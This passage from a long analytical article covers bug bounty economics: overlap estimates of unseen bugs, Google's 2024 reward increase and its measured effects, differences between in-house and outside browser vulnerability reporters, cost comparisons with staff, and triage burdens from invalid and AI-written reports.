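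The higher rates are the better guide for a bug bounty program because they describe flaws that people report to companies. Neither study separates newcomers from veterans.

### Estimating the bugs that nobody has found

*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation by Ablon, Herr and colleagues, lists two possible explanations for RAND's low collision rate: there may be very many flaws, or flaws may be hard to find. Knowing how many flaws each side found helps to distinguish between them.

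Suppose the web shop's veterans find 40 bugs and its newcomers find 30 during the same month, with 12 bugs on both lists. The overlap method from the earlier example of two hunters then gives a total of 100:

Estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different bugs, which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 unseen. The earlier example had lists of the same sizes but 20 shared bugs, and its estimated total was 60. With only 12 shared bugs, the estimate of 100 has a standard error of about 19 from chance alone.

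The estimate is too low if some bugs are easier to find than others, and the error can be large. Suppose the shop has 20 easy bugs and 180 hard ones. The veterans find 80% of the easy bugs and 13.3% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. The newcomers find 60% and 10%, for a total of 30. On average, the two groups share 9.6 easy bugs and 2.4 hard ones, again 12 in all, so the estimate is still 100, half the true total.

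Real flaws seem to differ in how easy they are to rediscover. If all of Chrome's flaws were equally easy to rediscover, the observed rediscovery rate of 10.8% implies that about 6% of those with one duplicate would have a second. Herr and colleagues found about 20%. For Firefox and Android, equal difficulty would give about 7% and 12%, but the actual figures were around 30%. The researchers suggest that rediscovered flaws may be comparatively shallow. The same pattern could also appear if hunters follow each other or if some flaws stay unfixed for longer.

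Differences between hunters bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose the shop has 40 display bugs and 40 payment bugs, and the newcomers know more about payments. The same counts of 40, 30 and 12 can then come from a shop with only 80 bugs, as the last row of this table shows.

| What differs | True number of bugs | Veterans find | Newcomers find | New bugs a second, equally skilled group of veterans would add |
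|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only overall success | 100 | 40% of all bugs | 30% of all bugs | 24 |
| Difficulty of bugs | 200 | 80% of easy, 13.3% of hard | 60% of easy, 10% of hard | 24 |
| Skills of hunters | 80 | 80% of display, 20% of payment | 25% of display, 50% of payment | 13 |

In all three cases, the newcomers add 18 bugs to the veterans' 40. In the first two, recruiting more veterans instead would have added 24. In the third, the newcomers are the better recruits because they find bugs that veterans tend to miss. The overlap is 12 in every case, so the shop can't use it to work out which case it is in. Sorting the reports by type would help, because in the third case two thirds of the newcomers' finds are payment bugs, compared with a fifth of the veterans'.

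The timing of fixes can also distort the estimate. If the shop had fixed half of the veterans' bugs before the newcomers started, the newcomers could have matched only about six of them. They would have looked more original without searching any differently, and the estimate of unseen bugs would have been too high. Newcomers who read the veterans' published reports, or who use the same AI tool, will find more of the same bugs, which makes the estimate too low.

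### How much of the claim is inference

Direct evidence shows that productive reporters specialize in different flaws within the same software, but it is still mostly an inference that newcomers find different bugs from established hunters. The Wooyun study supports this inference only indirectly, because occasional hunters weren't necessarily new and often worked on different websites. Rediscovery rates show that many reported flaws have only one known finder, but they don't show that this finder was especially likely to be a newcomer.

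It is reasonable to infer that newcomers find different bugs. First-time reporters keep getting credit for flaws in Mozilla and Linux, so they reach at least some flaws before veterans do. New top researchers also joined Google's program when it raised its rewards. But a veteran might have found the same flaws soon afterwards.

Alexopoulos and colleagues have published their data and code, so it would be fairly easy to run a partial test by comparing the types of flaw that first-time and returning reporters found in the same project and year. If the types were the same, newcomers might still be worth having for the extra hours they put in, but the case for recruiting them over keeping veterans would be much weaker.

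## Can higher rewards attract better hunters?

In July 2024, Google more than tripled the top reward in its main bug bounty program, which had barely changed its rewards since 2013. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* uses this increase to measure how money affects the number and value of bugs, and whether it mainly influences veterans or newcomers. The researchers worked at Google and had access to its internal records. They also had a stake in the result, since one of them, Krzysztof Kotowicz, had co-written the announcement quoted in TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*.

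Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws that let an attacker run commands on its servers through its most sensitive systems. Rewards for less serious flaws rose too. In an ordinary Google product, a flaw like the one in the web shop's invoices would have earned at most $5,000 before the increase, but could earn $13,337 afterwards if it exposed personal information. Rewards for Google's lowest-priority products hardly changed.

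The study covers 957 bugs that 487 hunters found between January 2023 and December 2024, 18 months before the reward increase and six months after it. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped reports that revealed no security flaw. They also excluded bugs from grants and live hacking events, which Google often aims at top hunters. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from two other Google programs, one for abuse and one for open-source software, where rewards stayed the same.

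### What changed after the increase

Google received about 13 more bugs a month than before, a rise of 37%. In the comparison programs, the number rose 11%, from 14.9 to 16.5 a month, which could easily be due to chance.

The largest relative change was in Google's most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0. Hunters found about six bugs there in the 18 months before the reward increase and 20 in the six months after it, a rise from one every three months to more than three a month. Google's reviewers also marked more reports as having exceptional merit. They rated more bugs as high or critical severity, although these did not make up a significantly larger share of all bugs.

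A difference between two averages could reflect a trend that had started earlier. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design, fitting separate lines to the monthly counts before and after July 2024 and measuring the gap between them at that point. The estimated jump for all bugs was 13.1 a month, but it was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.5 to 28.6).

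A difficult bug can take months to find, so there is little reason to expect a sudden jump. The researchers also tested whether the monthly count began to climb faster after July. They estimated that it rose by an extra 3.7 bugs each month, but this estimate was not significant either. Six monthly counts are too few to estimate a new trend well.

### How much a bigger reward buys

Economists describe the response to a price with an elasticity:

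Elasticity = percentage change in bugs / percentage change in average reward

Suppose the web shop pays $500 each for ten bugs a month and then doubles its reward. With an elasticity of 0.2, it gets 12 bugs, and its bill rises from $5,000 to $12,000. The two extra bugs cost $3,500 each, because the shop also pays more for the ten it would have received anyway. With an elasticity of 2, it gets 30 bugs, and the 20 extra bugs cost $1,250 each.

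The researchers revised the paper after its first release, and two of their estimates fell.

| Bugs | Elasticity in the revised paper | 95% interval | Elasticity in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Most sensitive systems (Tier 0) | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 | 7.24 |
| High merit | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 | 2.16 |
| High or critical severity | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 | 0.26 |

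An elasticity above 1 means that the number of bugs rises by a larger percentage than the reward, and only the Tier 0 estimate is clearly above 1. Its interval is wide because there were so few Tier 0 bugs before the reward increase. If there had been nine earlier bugs instead of six, with the same average rewards, the elasticity would have been about 4.6, and with three it would have been about 15.

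The average payment for a Tier 0 bug rose by 124%, from $7,417 to $16,626, and the number of these bugs rose tenfold. If every equal percentage raise had the same proportional effect, a 10% raise would bring about 31% more of them, not the 72% that the 7.24 figure might suggest.

Even so, Google seems to have got good value for its extra spending on Tier 0 bugs. Its monthly payments for them rose by about $53,000, or roughly $17,600 for each additional bug. The overall result looks much more expensive. A 37% rise in bugs and an elasticity of 0.206 imply that the average reward rose by about 180%, so Google's total monthly payments nearly quadrupled.

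The average reward is an imperfect measure of price, because it also rises when hunters find more valuable bugs. In the comparison programs, it rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although Google had not changed what it offered. If more valuable bugs also raised the average in the main program, the true response to a higher price for the same bug was stronger than 0.21.

### Why most reports respond so little

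Sridhar and Ng had earlier estimated that the elasticity of all valid reports with respect to the bounty was 0.1 to 0.2 for the median HackerOne program. In their main regressions, doubling the bounty is associated with about half an extra report a month, compared with the four that the median program receives. They concluded that hunters are largely motivated by things other than money.

This is compatible with a very strong response for the most valuable bugs, because those bugs are rare. Tier 0 bugs made up only about 1% of Google's total before the increase. A tenfold rise in their number raised the total by about 8%, so if nothing else had changed, the elasticity for all bugs would have been below 0.05. A count of all valid reports mostly measures how rewards affect the number of ordinary bugs reported.

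Sridhar and Ng thought their estimate was probably too low because they couldn't control for severity. HackerOne's program managers had also told them that new hunters, eager for exposure, care least about price, while the best hunters have more opportunities and care more. This was the managers' opinion rather than a measurement, but Google's results fit it.

If higher rewards do attract better hunters, rich companies could outbid smaller ones for the best people. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, replied that hunters need at least two or three years to earn a top reputation, so smaller companies can rely on those who are still building one. HackerOne sells its services to those smaller companies. A company with a rare, difficult flaw also may not be able to wait for a hunter to gain the experience to find it.

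### Veterans and newcomers

The researchers classed hunters as veterans if they had submitted a report between 2018 and the increase, and as new if they first submitted one after it. Veterans found fewer bugs in total after July 2024 than before. Any fixed group of hunters shrinks as people leave, which could explain the decline, so it doesn't show that higher rewards failed to motivate veterans.

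To allow for this, the researchers divided the record into half-year windows and redefined veterans at the start of each. Newcomers found a larger share of the bugs in the second half of 2024 than in either the previous half-year or the same months of 2023. However, the additional high-value bugs came mainly from veterans, who seem to have turned their attention to the bugs whose rewards had risen most.

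The number of newcomers arriving each month stayed roughly level, but a small group of them were very productive, finding more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, including more high-value ones. The researchers checked that this wasn't due to one exceptional person. But findings per hunter are so uneven that some groups of newcomers will include more prolific people than others by chance, and there were only a few earlier groups to compare.

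The increase therefore attracted more productive newcomers, though not necessarily better hunters. They could have had more skill or better tools, or the higher rewards could have persuaded similar people to work longer hours. The researchers mention both possibilities but had no data to distinguish them.

### Professional and incidental hunters

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* explains these results by dividing hunters into two types. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while using Google's products, or search as a hobby. They need enough money to make reproducing and reporting the flaw worthwhile, but a larger reward doesn't make them come across more flaws. Professional hunters depend on bounties for much of their income, so they compare what different searches are likely to pay.

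If a professional values her time at $100 an hour and expects a 300-hour search to succeed half the time, she needs a reward of at least $60,000 to break even. The old maximum of $31,337 was too low for her, but the new one is high enough. This is the cost threshold from the contest model, and it explains how a raise could bring in reports of bugs that veterans had always been able to find. Few searches pay that much, however, since the average Tier 0 payment after the increase was still under $17,000.

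The two types fit the findings that the number of newcomers stayed level, since most would be incidental hunters, and that a few newcomers were very productive. But the researchers had no records of anyone's job, income or hours, and they inferred the types from the same results the types are supposed to explain. They also suggest that the response among ordinary bugs may have been weak because hunters were already finding nearly all the easy ones. In that case, a higher reward would bring in few more, whatever motivates the hunters.

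### What else could have caused the rise

Google launched a separate program for its Cloud products in October 2024. The researchers kept Cloud bugs in the main analysis because the original program had covered them. When they excluded Cloud bugs from the whole period, 500 bugs remained and the overall increase disappeared, so publicity around the Cloud launch may have caused much of that increase. A large grant in December may also have hidden an increase in the remaining bugs by drawing top hunters away from their usual work. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still rose significantly without Cloud, so the evidence that higher rewards bring in valuable bugs is stronger than the evidence that they bring in more bugs overall.

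Changes in labeling are a more serious problem for the count of valuable bugs. TechRadar reported that the July announcement also introduced a multiplier for report quality, which halves the reward for a poor report and raises it by half for an exceptional one. This gave hunters a reason to write better reports about the same flaws and reviewers a new reason to notice exceptional ones. Either could have raised the number of high-merit reports even if no one found better bugs.

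Google also changed its reward categories. The most sensitive category in the old reward table covered applications that could let an attacker take over a Google account, while the new Tier 0 also covers flaws with "global impact". Unless reviewers sorted the earlier bugs by the new definition, some of the tenfold rise could come from the wider category. Reviewers could provide an independent check by grading a sample of reports from both periods without seeing the dates.

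Easier payment is a less likely explanation. According to Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, hunters could choose to be paid through Bugcrowd starting June 20, three weeks before the increase. But this option applied to all of Google's programs, and the comparison programs barely grew.

The live events are harder to rule out. Google (2025) reports that it brought 16 hunters to Las Vegas in August 2024 and 40 of its top hunters to Málaga in October to train, share skills and hack. The researchers removed the bugs found at these events, but could not remove the effect of anything hunters learned there and used afterwards. They also had no data on how many flaws were available to find. If Google released a lot of new code in its sensitive systems that autumn, hunters might have found more flaws there even at the old rewards.

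### Where the extra effort came from

The study measured hunters' work for Google but not whether they did less work elsewhere. If the productive newcomers had previously searched for flaws in Apple's or Microsoft's products, some of Google's gain was a loss for those companies. The researchers knew of no major reward increase at Google's main competitors during the period, so Google's offer improved relative to theirs. If every company had tripled its top reward at once, Google would probably have gained less.

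The competition also included Google's own programs. In August 2024, Google restructured its rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser, which now reach $250,000, and announced rewards of up to $300,000 for flaws in its leading mobile apps. Those offers may have drawn hunters away from the program in the study, which would make the effect of its increase look smaller than it was. Exploit brokers, who buy flaws and may resell them to attackers, offer far more than bounty programs for a narrow set of flaws, but the researchers could not track their prices.

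Finding out whether hunters moved would require records of their submissions to other companies, just as the dispute over new programs on HackerOne would require records of submissions elsewhere.

### After 2024

An appendix to the revised paper extends the counts through September 2025. The total number of bugs kept growing, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. The researchers suggest that hunters may have found many of the accessible ones in late 2024. If so, the elasticity of 7.24 partly reflects a one-time gain, and Google would have to keep raising rewards or releasing new code to maintain the rate of these discoveries.

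The number of newcomers, which had been flat in 2024, also grew. This could be a delayed effect of the rewards, but by then AI tools had made it easier to start hunting, and other companies had raised their own rewards. The comparison programs also stopped being useful, because Google added AI products to its abuse program, which brought in new bugs.

Across all of Google's programs, payments also rose much faster than the number of people paid. Google paid $17.1 million to 747 hunters in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 in 2024, according to heise online's news report *Google*. The number of paid hunters rose by 13% and the average per hunter by 28%, to about $22,900. But invitations may explain much of this. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists four invite-only events that paid about $2.9 million in total, while the two events in Las Vegas and Málaga paid $370,000 the year before.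 If the annual totals include these payments, growth in event payments accounts for nearly half of the overall increase.

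## What do outside hunters find that in-house teams do not?

Google and Mozilla pay outside hunters to look for flaws in web browsers that their own staff also test. If the hunters mostly report flaws that staff would soon have found, the companies gain little beyond finding them sooner. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared the two groups using 25,358 valid reports from Chromium's bug tracker, dated 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 from Firefox's, dated 2012 to 2022. Outsiders made 48% of the Chromium reports and 30% of the Firefox ones, counting duplicates.

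In-house teams and outside hunters reported significantly different mixes of flaws in both browsers, and the researchers concluded that bounty programs complement in-house expertise. But outsiders mostly search software that staff have already tested, so they could report different flaws even with the same skills as staff.

### Telling insiders from outsiders

The researchers first sorted Chromium reports by email address. An address belonging to Google, Chromium or the ClusterFuzz fuzzing system usually meant an internal report. But some outsiders had reported flaws privately, and Google staff or ClusterFuzz had then entered them in the tracker. To find these, the researchers searched the comments for phrases such as "originally reported by" or "thanks to" next to a name. They identified the actual reporter for 98% of valid external reports.

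Mozilla labels Firefox reports that come from outsiders, but the labels missed about 650 of them. These made up roughly a third of all the Firefox reports the study eventually classed as external, so relying on the labels alone would have badly understated the outsiders' share.

*On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2023 comparison, covers only Chromium but separates Google's human staff from its automated tools. It attributes 7,505 of the 11,632 valid internal reports to tools, so the "in-house team" in the 2023 comparison is largely automated.

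### Different flaws in the same browser

In Chromium, insiders most often reported memory-bounds errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. These made up 32.5% of internal reports. Outsiders most often reported expired pointers, in which a program tries to use memory it has already released. In Firefox, memory-bounds errors were the most common type for both groups, but outsiders found the most flaws in the code that represents web pages, while insiders found the most in the code that compiles JavaScript.

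The 2021 study looked at flaws that affected Chromium's stable releases, the versions ordinary people use. Memory-bounds errors made up 43% of reports from Google's staff, 30% of those from its automated tools and 22% of those from outsiders, so the gap between staff and tools was larger than the gap between tools and outsiders. User-interface flaws made up a larger share of outsiders' reports than of the others.

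These percentages cover only a small share of the valid reports. The researchers took flaw types from a public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and only 3,166 of the 21,169 reports had a catalog number.

With thousands of reports, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The published test result for severity in stable releases implies a Cramér's V of about 0.15, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. The groups differed more in which parts of the browser they found flaws in, but that test divided the reports among hundreds of components, many of which probably had too few reports for the test to be reliable.

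The two versions also differ on who finds the worst flaws. In the 2021 version, human staff reported a higher share of critical and high-severity flaws than outsiders did. In the 2023 version, outsiders were more common among those who reported critical flaws. The later comparison grouped staff with tools, which may explain the difference.

### What is left after staff have searched

Suppose the web shop has 60 display bugs and 40 payment bugs, and that staff and outsiders are equally skilled. Each group can find 80% of the display bugs and 20% of the payment bugs present when it starts. The staff go first and find 48 display bugs and eight payment bugs, so 14% of their findings are payment bugs. The shop fixes these, leaving 12 display bugs and 32 payment bugs. The outsiders then find about ten display bugs and six payment bugs, so 40% of their findings are payment bugs. Their share is higher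 only because they searched after most of the display bugs had been fixed, so it doesn't show that they are better at finding payment bugs.

Sivagnanam and colleagues looked separately at flaws that affected stable releases, which outsiders can search as easily as staff can, and the differences between the groups remained. They concluded that staff's earlier access to new code can't explain all of the differences.

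This evidence is useful partly because Google's human staff were not concentrating on unreleased code. About 90% of their reports concerned stable releases, compared with 81% of outsiders' reports. About half of the automated tools' reports concerned the newest builds. Outsiders may also have less reason to search those builds, since under the *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* Google is interested in flaws that reach the Stable, Beta and Dev versions.

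But restricting the comparison to stable releases doesn't make the conditions equal. Someone may have found a bug that affects a stable release while examining newer code that contained the same flaw. Staff may also know the design better, or be assigned to check a particular part of the browser. A Google employee whose job is to secure memory handling will mostly report memory errors, even if she could find other kinds of bugs.

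Another explanation is experience. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and hackers about how they find flaws and learned to do so. The two groups followed similar processes but got different results, mostly because their breadth of experience differed. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* builds on the common process derived from these interviews.

On this account, a hunter who has broken into 30 companies' websites may recognize the shop's invoice flaw faster than a tester who has worked on one product. The shop could get some of the same benefit by training its testers on other companies' flaws.

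The interviews make this explanation plausible for an ordinary company, but they are weaker evidence about Google. Votipka's testers were traditional in-house software testers, who check software before release, while Google also employs security specialists. The hackers included people who worked under contract as well as for bounties. The interviewees also described how they think they find flaws, which may differ from what they do.

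### Would staff have found the same flaws anyway?

Atefi and colleagues used rediscovery to estimate how hard flaws are to find. They counted a duplicate only if someone other than the original reporter submitted it. They also compared stable releases with the development versions that testers use.

| Version | Flaws reported more than once | Outside reporters | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
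| Chromium, stable | 8.63% | 1,297 | 81 |
| Chromium, development | 4.26% | 198 | 12 |
| Firefox, stable | 9.27% | 413 | 74 |
| Firefox, development | 12.37% | 285 | 103 |

Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many outside reporters as its development versions, and flaws in them stayed unfixed more than six times as long. Yet the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. The researchers infer that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, because people catch the easy ones during development. The Firefox figures are weaker evidence for this, because its stable releases had more reporters but their flaws were fixed slightly sooner.

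The inference is reasonable but rests on a crude comparison. In both browsers, rediscoveries were most common soon after the first report, so later weeks without a fix add fewer duplicates than the early days. The researchers interpret this clustering as a sign that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

If so, an outsider who reports an easily found flaw has probably saved the company only a few days, while one who reports a well-hidden flaw may have saved it years. A bounty based on severity pays both the same. Atefi and colleagues suggest that companies could also consider other properties of a flaw when setting rewards. In Chromium, for example, people rediscovered permission flaws more often than other common types.

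These rates combine outsiders and insiders, so they can't show how many of the outsiders' flaws staff would have found. A researcher could use the published data to count how often an insider later reported an outsider's flaw. That count would be too low, because staff can read the tracker and have no reason to report a known flaw again. ClusterFuzz would give a better measure if it kept searching for known flaws and recorded every match.

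### Comparing reports with real attacks

A bounty program protects users best if hunters find the flaws that attackers would otherwise use. Both versions of the study therefore list flaws that attackers had exploited, but the two lists are very different.

In 2021, the researchers searched Chromium's tracker for phrases such as "exploited in the wild" and "zero day", checked the results by hand and found 170 exploited flaws, 92 of which outsiders had reported. In 2023, they started from a US government catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and extended it with a similar search. They found 18 for Firefox and only 37 for Chromium, even though the data now covered another year and a half.

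The conclusions changed with the list of exploited flaws. In 2021, exploited flaws differed significantly from outsiders' other reports in type but not in severity. In 2023, they differed in severity, but their types did not differ significantly from those of all other flaws. In Chromium, 71.4% of the exploited flaws were high severity, compared with 45.3% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8%. These results are a poor basis for redesigning rewards because they depend so much on how an exploited flaw is defined.

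Both versions of the study found that exploited flaws mostly affect stable releases. In the 2023 version, all 37 exploited Chromium flaws did, compared with 78.9% of outsiders' reports. This is unsurprising, because attackers want to reach ordinary users, who run stable releases. Searching development versions is still useful, because a flaw fixed there never reaches those users, and Atefi and colleagues recommend encouraging hunters to do more of it.

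Exploited flaws could differ from reported ones even if staff, hunters and attackers all had the same skills. Attackers can exploit only flaws that staff and hunters haven't already removed, and studies can include only attacks that somebody noticed.

### What Chrome and Firefox paid

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) also gave an early estimate, based on browser bounties, of what outsiders cost compared with employees. It found that Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties over three years, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 Firefox bounties. The bounties accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Most reward recipients had received only one, although Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers* quotes the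 study as finding similar participation in Chrome's program from repeat and first-time contributors.

Google paid an average of about $1,160 per bounty, with a few much larger prizes, while Mozilla paid a fixed $3,000. Chrome and Firefox also differed in their code and in how many people searched them, so the comparison doesn't prove that Google's reward structure was better.

During this period, outside reports to Google's program fell. Chromium Blog's *Chromium Vulnerability Rewards Program* (2012) announced larger rewards that August and interpreted the "significant drop-off" as a sign that bugs were getting harder to find. As with other programs whose reports declined, hunters could also have been searching less. The drop may have been brief, since Atefi and colleagues counted 741 outside reports in 2012, up from 590 in 2011.

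SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* quotes a comparison between the costs of bounty programs and employees. Chrome's program cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658, while Finifter and colleagues estimated that a member of a browser security team cost about $500 a day, based on a $100,000 salary and 50% overhead. Google had paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable releases, while its most prolific internal researcher had found 263 flaws.

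The $500 estimate of an employee's daily cost is slightly too high if the programs' costs are spread over every day of the year. An employee who costs $150,000 a year costs $411 per calendar day, so Chrome's program cost as much as 1.2 employees and Firefox's as much as 1.6. If the internal researcher found her 263 flaws in the same three years, each cost Google about $1,700. Google paid outsiders roughly $400,000 for flaws in stable releases, or about $1,080 each.

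Outsiders were therefore cheaper per flaw than even a star employee, but not by a huge margin. An employee may also fix flaws, review designs and check other people's reports. Most employees presumably found fewer flaws than the star, which would favor the bounty program. Google and Mozilla each hired at least three successful hunters, so they evidently valued having both employees and outside hunters.

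### Comparing a bounty program with a salary

Walshe and Simpson later made a similar estimate for HackerOne. They divided each program's total payments by its age and got an average of $230 a day, or $83,950 a year, for about 156 valid reports. They put the first-year cost of another software engineer at $65,133, so the average program cost less than two engineers.

The 95% interval for the average program's annual cost runs from about $46,000 to $122,000, or the cost of 0.7 to 1.9 engineers. The comparison depends as much on the choice of employee. Walshe and Simpson used the average salary of a London software engineer plus the cost of hiring, but left out the overhead that Finifter and colleagues included. The average program costs 56% as much as the $150,000 security employee in the browser study.

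Sridhar and Ng object that the estimate omits platform fees and internal labor. HackerOne charged organizations a 5% surcharge on bounties even when hosting was free, which would add about $4,200 to the average, and it also sold fully managed programs. Organizations also need staff to triage reports and fix flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes the broader point that a bounty's price is not the cost of producing a validated finding, which includes unsuccessful searches and the hours spent confirming a flaw and assessing its impact. In a bounty program, hunters bear the cost of unsuccessful searches themselves, which is one reason a crowd looks cheap to the organization.

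The estimate of benefits is also shaky. Walshe and Simpson expected an average program to receive 13 critical reports a year. At their average payment for critical flaws, those reports alone would come to about $103,000, more than the whole program supposedly costs, so the disclosed reports behind these figures are probably not typical. A more basic limitation, which Walshe and Simpson acknowledge, is that they had no measure of how many flaws an extra engineer would find or prevent.

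### Hack the Pentagon

In 2016, the US Department of Defense invited hunters to test some of its public websites in a pilot called Hack the Pentagon. More than 1,400 people registered, and over 250 submitted at least one report. Hunters found 138 valid, distinct flaws over the whole pilot, which lasted more than three weeks. Walshe and Simpson mistakenly write that hunters found the 138 within six hours.

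The pilot cost about $150,000, around half of which went to hunters. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, said hiring an outside firm for a security audit would have cost more than $1 million. Each flaw the hunters found cost about $1,090, so a firm charging $1 million would have had to find about 920 flaws to match that rate.

Carter compared only prices. No firm tested the same websites at the same time, so nobody knows whether one would have found the same 138 flaws, fewer, or a more serious set. An audit might also have included work that hunters don't do, such as reviewing the systems' design. The case shows that a large crowd can find many flaws on public websites for relatively little money, but not that a contractor would have missed them.

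### A comparison with equal hours and access

To separate the effect of skill from the effects of who tests first and what access they have, a company would have to give staff and outsiders the same frozen version of its software at the same time, with the same source code and documents. Each group would get the same total paid hours, and neither would see the other's reports. The company would record every duplicate, and reviewers who didn't know who had found each flaw would judge its severity.

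The web shop also needs to separate the effect of the crowd's size from the effect of who is in it. It could compare three groups that each search for 200 hours in total: five employees working 40 hours each, five outsiders working 40 hours each, and 50 outsiders working four hours each. Comparing the first two groups would show whether outsiders find different flaws, and comparing the last two would show whether spreading the work over more people helps. The shop would need to repeat this with several groups of each kind, because one exceptional person could determine the result of a single trial.

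Audit contests for smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) come closer to these conditions than ordinary bounties do. Contestants typically examine the same fixed version of the source code during the same few days or weeks. Some contests split the reward among everyone who finds a flaw, which gives contestants a reason to report duplicates and leaves a record of them.

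However, contests don't usually record hours, and many projects hire an audit firm before they open the code to a crowd. The contestants then look for bugs the firm missed, just as browser hunters look for bugs that Google's staff and tools missed. No published study appears to have given a firm and an open crowd the same code at the same time with equal hours. A project that planned to hire both could come close to this comparison by scheduling them for the same week and keeping each group's findings from the other until both had finished.

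## What does a larger crowd cost in false and repeated reports?

Staff must triage every report, whether or not it describes a real flaw. Elastic, a software company that runs a bug bounty program on HackerOne, estimates in *Agents vs. agents* that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report and often has to set up a test system to check the claim. The best crowd for an organization can therefore be smaller than the crowd that finds the most bugs.

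Suppose the web shop has 100 bugs and invites all-round novices, each with a 1% chance of finding any given bug. On average, each novice sends one report of a real bug and three false ones. Each report takes 45 minutes to read, which costs the shop $75. A new bug is worth $2,000 to the shop, which pays a $500 bounty for it, so

Net gain = $1,500 × different bugs − $75 × reports

| Novices | Reports | Duplicates | Different bugs | Triage cost | Net gain |
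|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 11 | 39 | $15,000 | $44,000 |
| 100 | 400 | 37 | 63 | $30,000 | $65,000 |
| 160 | 640 | 80 | 80 | $48,000 | $72,000 |
| 300 | 1,200 | 205 | 95 | $90,000 | $53,000 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 401 | 99 | $150,000 | −$1,000 |

The net gain peaks at about 160 novices. The next novice would add a fifth of a new bug on average. That fifth is worth $300, the same as the cost of reading her four reports. A crowd of 500 finds almost every bug but leaves the shop slightly worse off than if it had invited nobody.

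The best crowd size depends heavily on the share of reports that describe real bugs. If each novice sent nine false reports instead of three, the best size would be about 69 novices, who would find half the bugs. If only 5% of reports were valid, or 19 false reports for each real one, the shop would only break even on the first novice.

A larger crowd also causes delays. An engineer who spends 40 hours a week on triage gets through about 53 reports. If 80 arrive every week, 267 are waiting after ten weeks, and a new report of the invoice flaw will sit unread for five weeks unless someone moves it up the queue. Attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Sridhar and Ng point out that slow fixes also lead to more duplicates.

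Faster triage doesn't help much if security teams don't have time to fix the valid bugs. HackerOne (2026) says teams resolve critical flaws 61% faster than two years ago, yet the backlog of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131%.

### Public and private programs

According to Sridhar and Ng, public programs engage about 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports. That is nearly three times as many per hunter, so crowd size alone can't explain the difference. Some of it is probably because private programs prefer hunters with a good record.

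The comparison lacks a matching figure for valid reports, which an organization would need to choose between a private and a public program. If valid reports rose in proportion to the number of hunters, a private program with 20 valid and 20 invalid reports would have 70 valid and 200 invalid ones as a public program. It would learn about more bugs, but its staff would read almost four reports for each valid one instead of two. Duplicates would worsen that ratio.

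### Giving hunters a reason to check their work

Invalid reports were a problem long before AI tools could write them. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites figures showing that 34.5% of reports to Bugcrowd's public programs between 2013 and mid-2015 were invalid. On HackerOne, the share was 54% before the platform introduced reputation requirements and report limits, and about 25% afterwards.

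In their model, a hunter divides her time between searching and checking what she has found. Suppose she makes D discoveries, of which a fraction Φ are real, and checks I of them. She reports everything except the discoveries she has found to be false:

Valid reports = ΦD

Invalid reports = (1 − Φ)(D − I)

Checking reduces only the invalid reports, which cost her nothing, so without a policy she doesn't check at all.

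The researchers compared three remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only hunters whose reports are valid often enough, and a report limit caps how many reports each hunter can send in a given period. The "validation reward" pays a higher bounty but deducts money for each invalid report. In their numerical example, 20% of discoveries are real, and a valid report is worth ten times the cost of processing a report.

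| Remedy | Largest gain in the organization's net benefit, quick checkers only | Largest gain with slow checkers added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Report limit | 55% | 13% |
| Validation reward | 69% | 52% |

The slow checkers find bugs as well as the quick ones but take longer to confirm them. The equations imply that the threshold that works best for quick checkers, 74% valid, makes them search less and send about a quarter fewer valid reports. At the same threshold and bounty, slow checkers would not search at all. Deductions can keep slow checkers in the program if the organization raises its bounty by about 70%, because they can then afford to pay for their mistakes.

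A report limit mostly restrains productive hunters, and it is easy to set it so strictly that it suppresses valid reports or so loosely that it does nothing. These percentages come from invented hunters and costs, so they are a poor guide to how much a real program would gain. The model also leaves out newcomers, who have no record to compare against a threshold.

### What happened at curl

AI tools made reports much easier to write, but at first did little to make them easier to check. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports in earlier years described real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. HackerOne's reputation system and program settings were not enough to keep the bad reports out.

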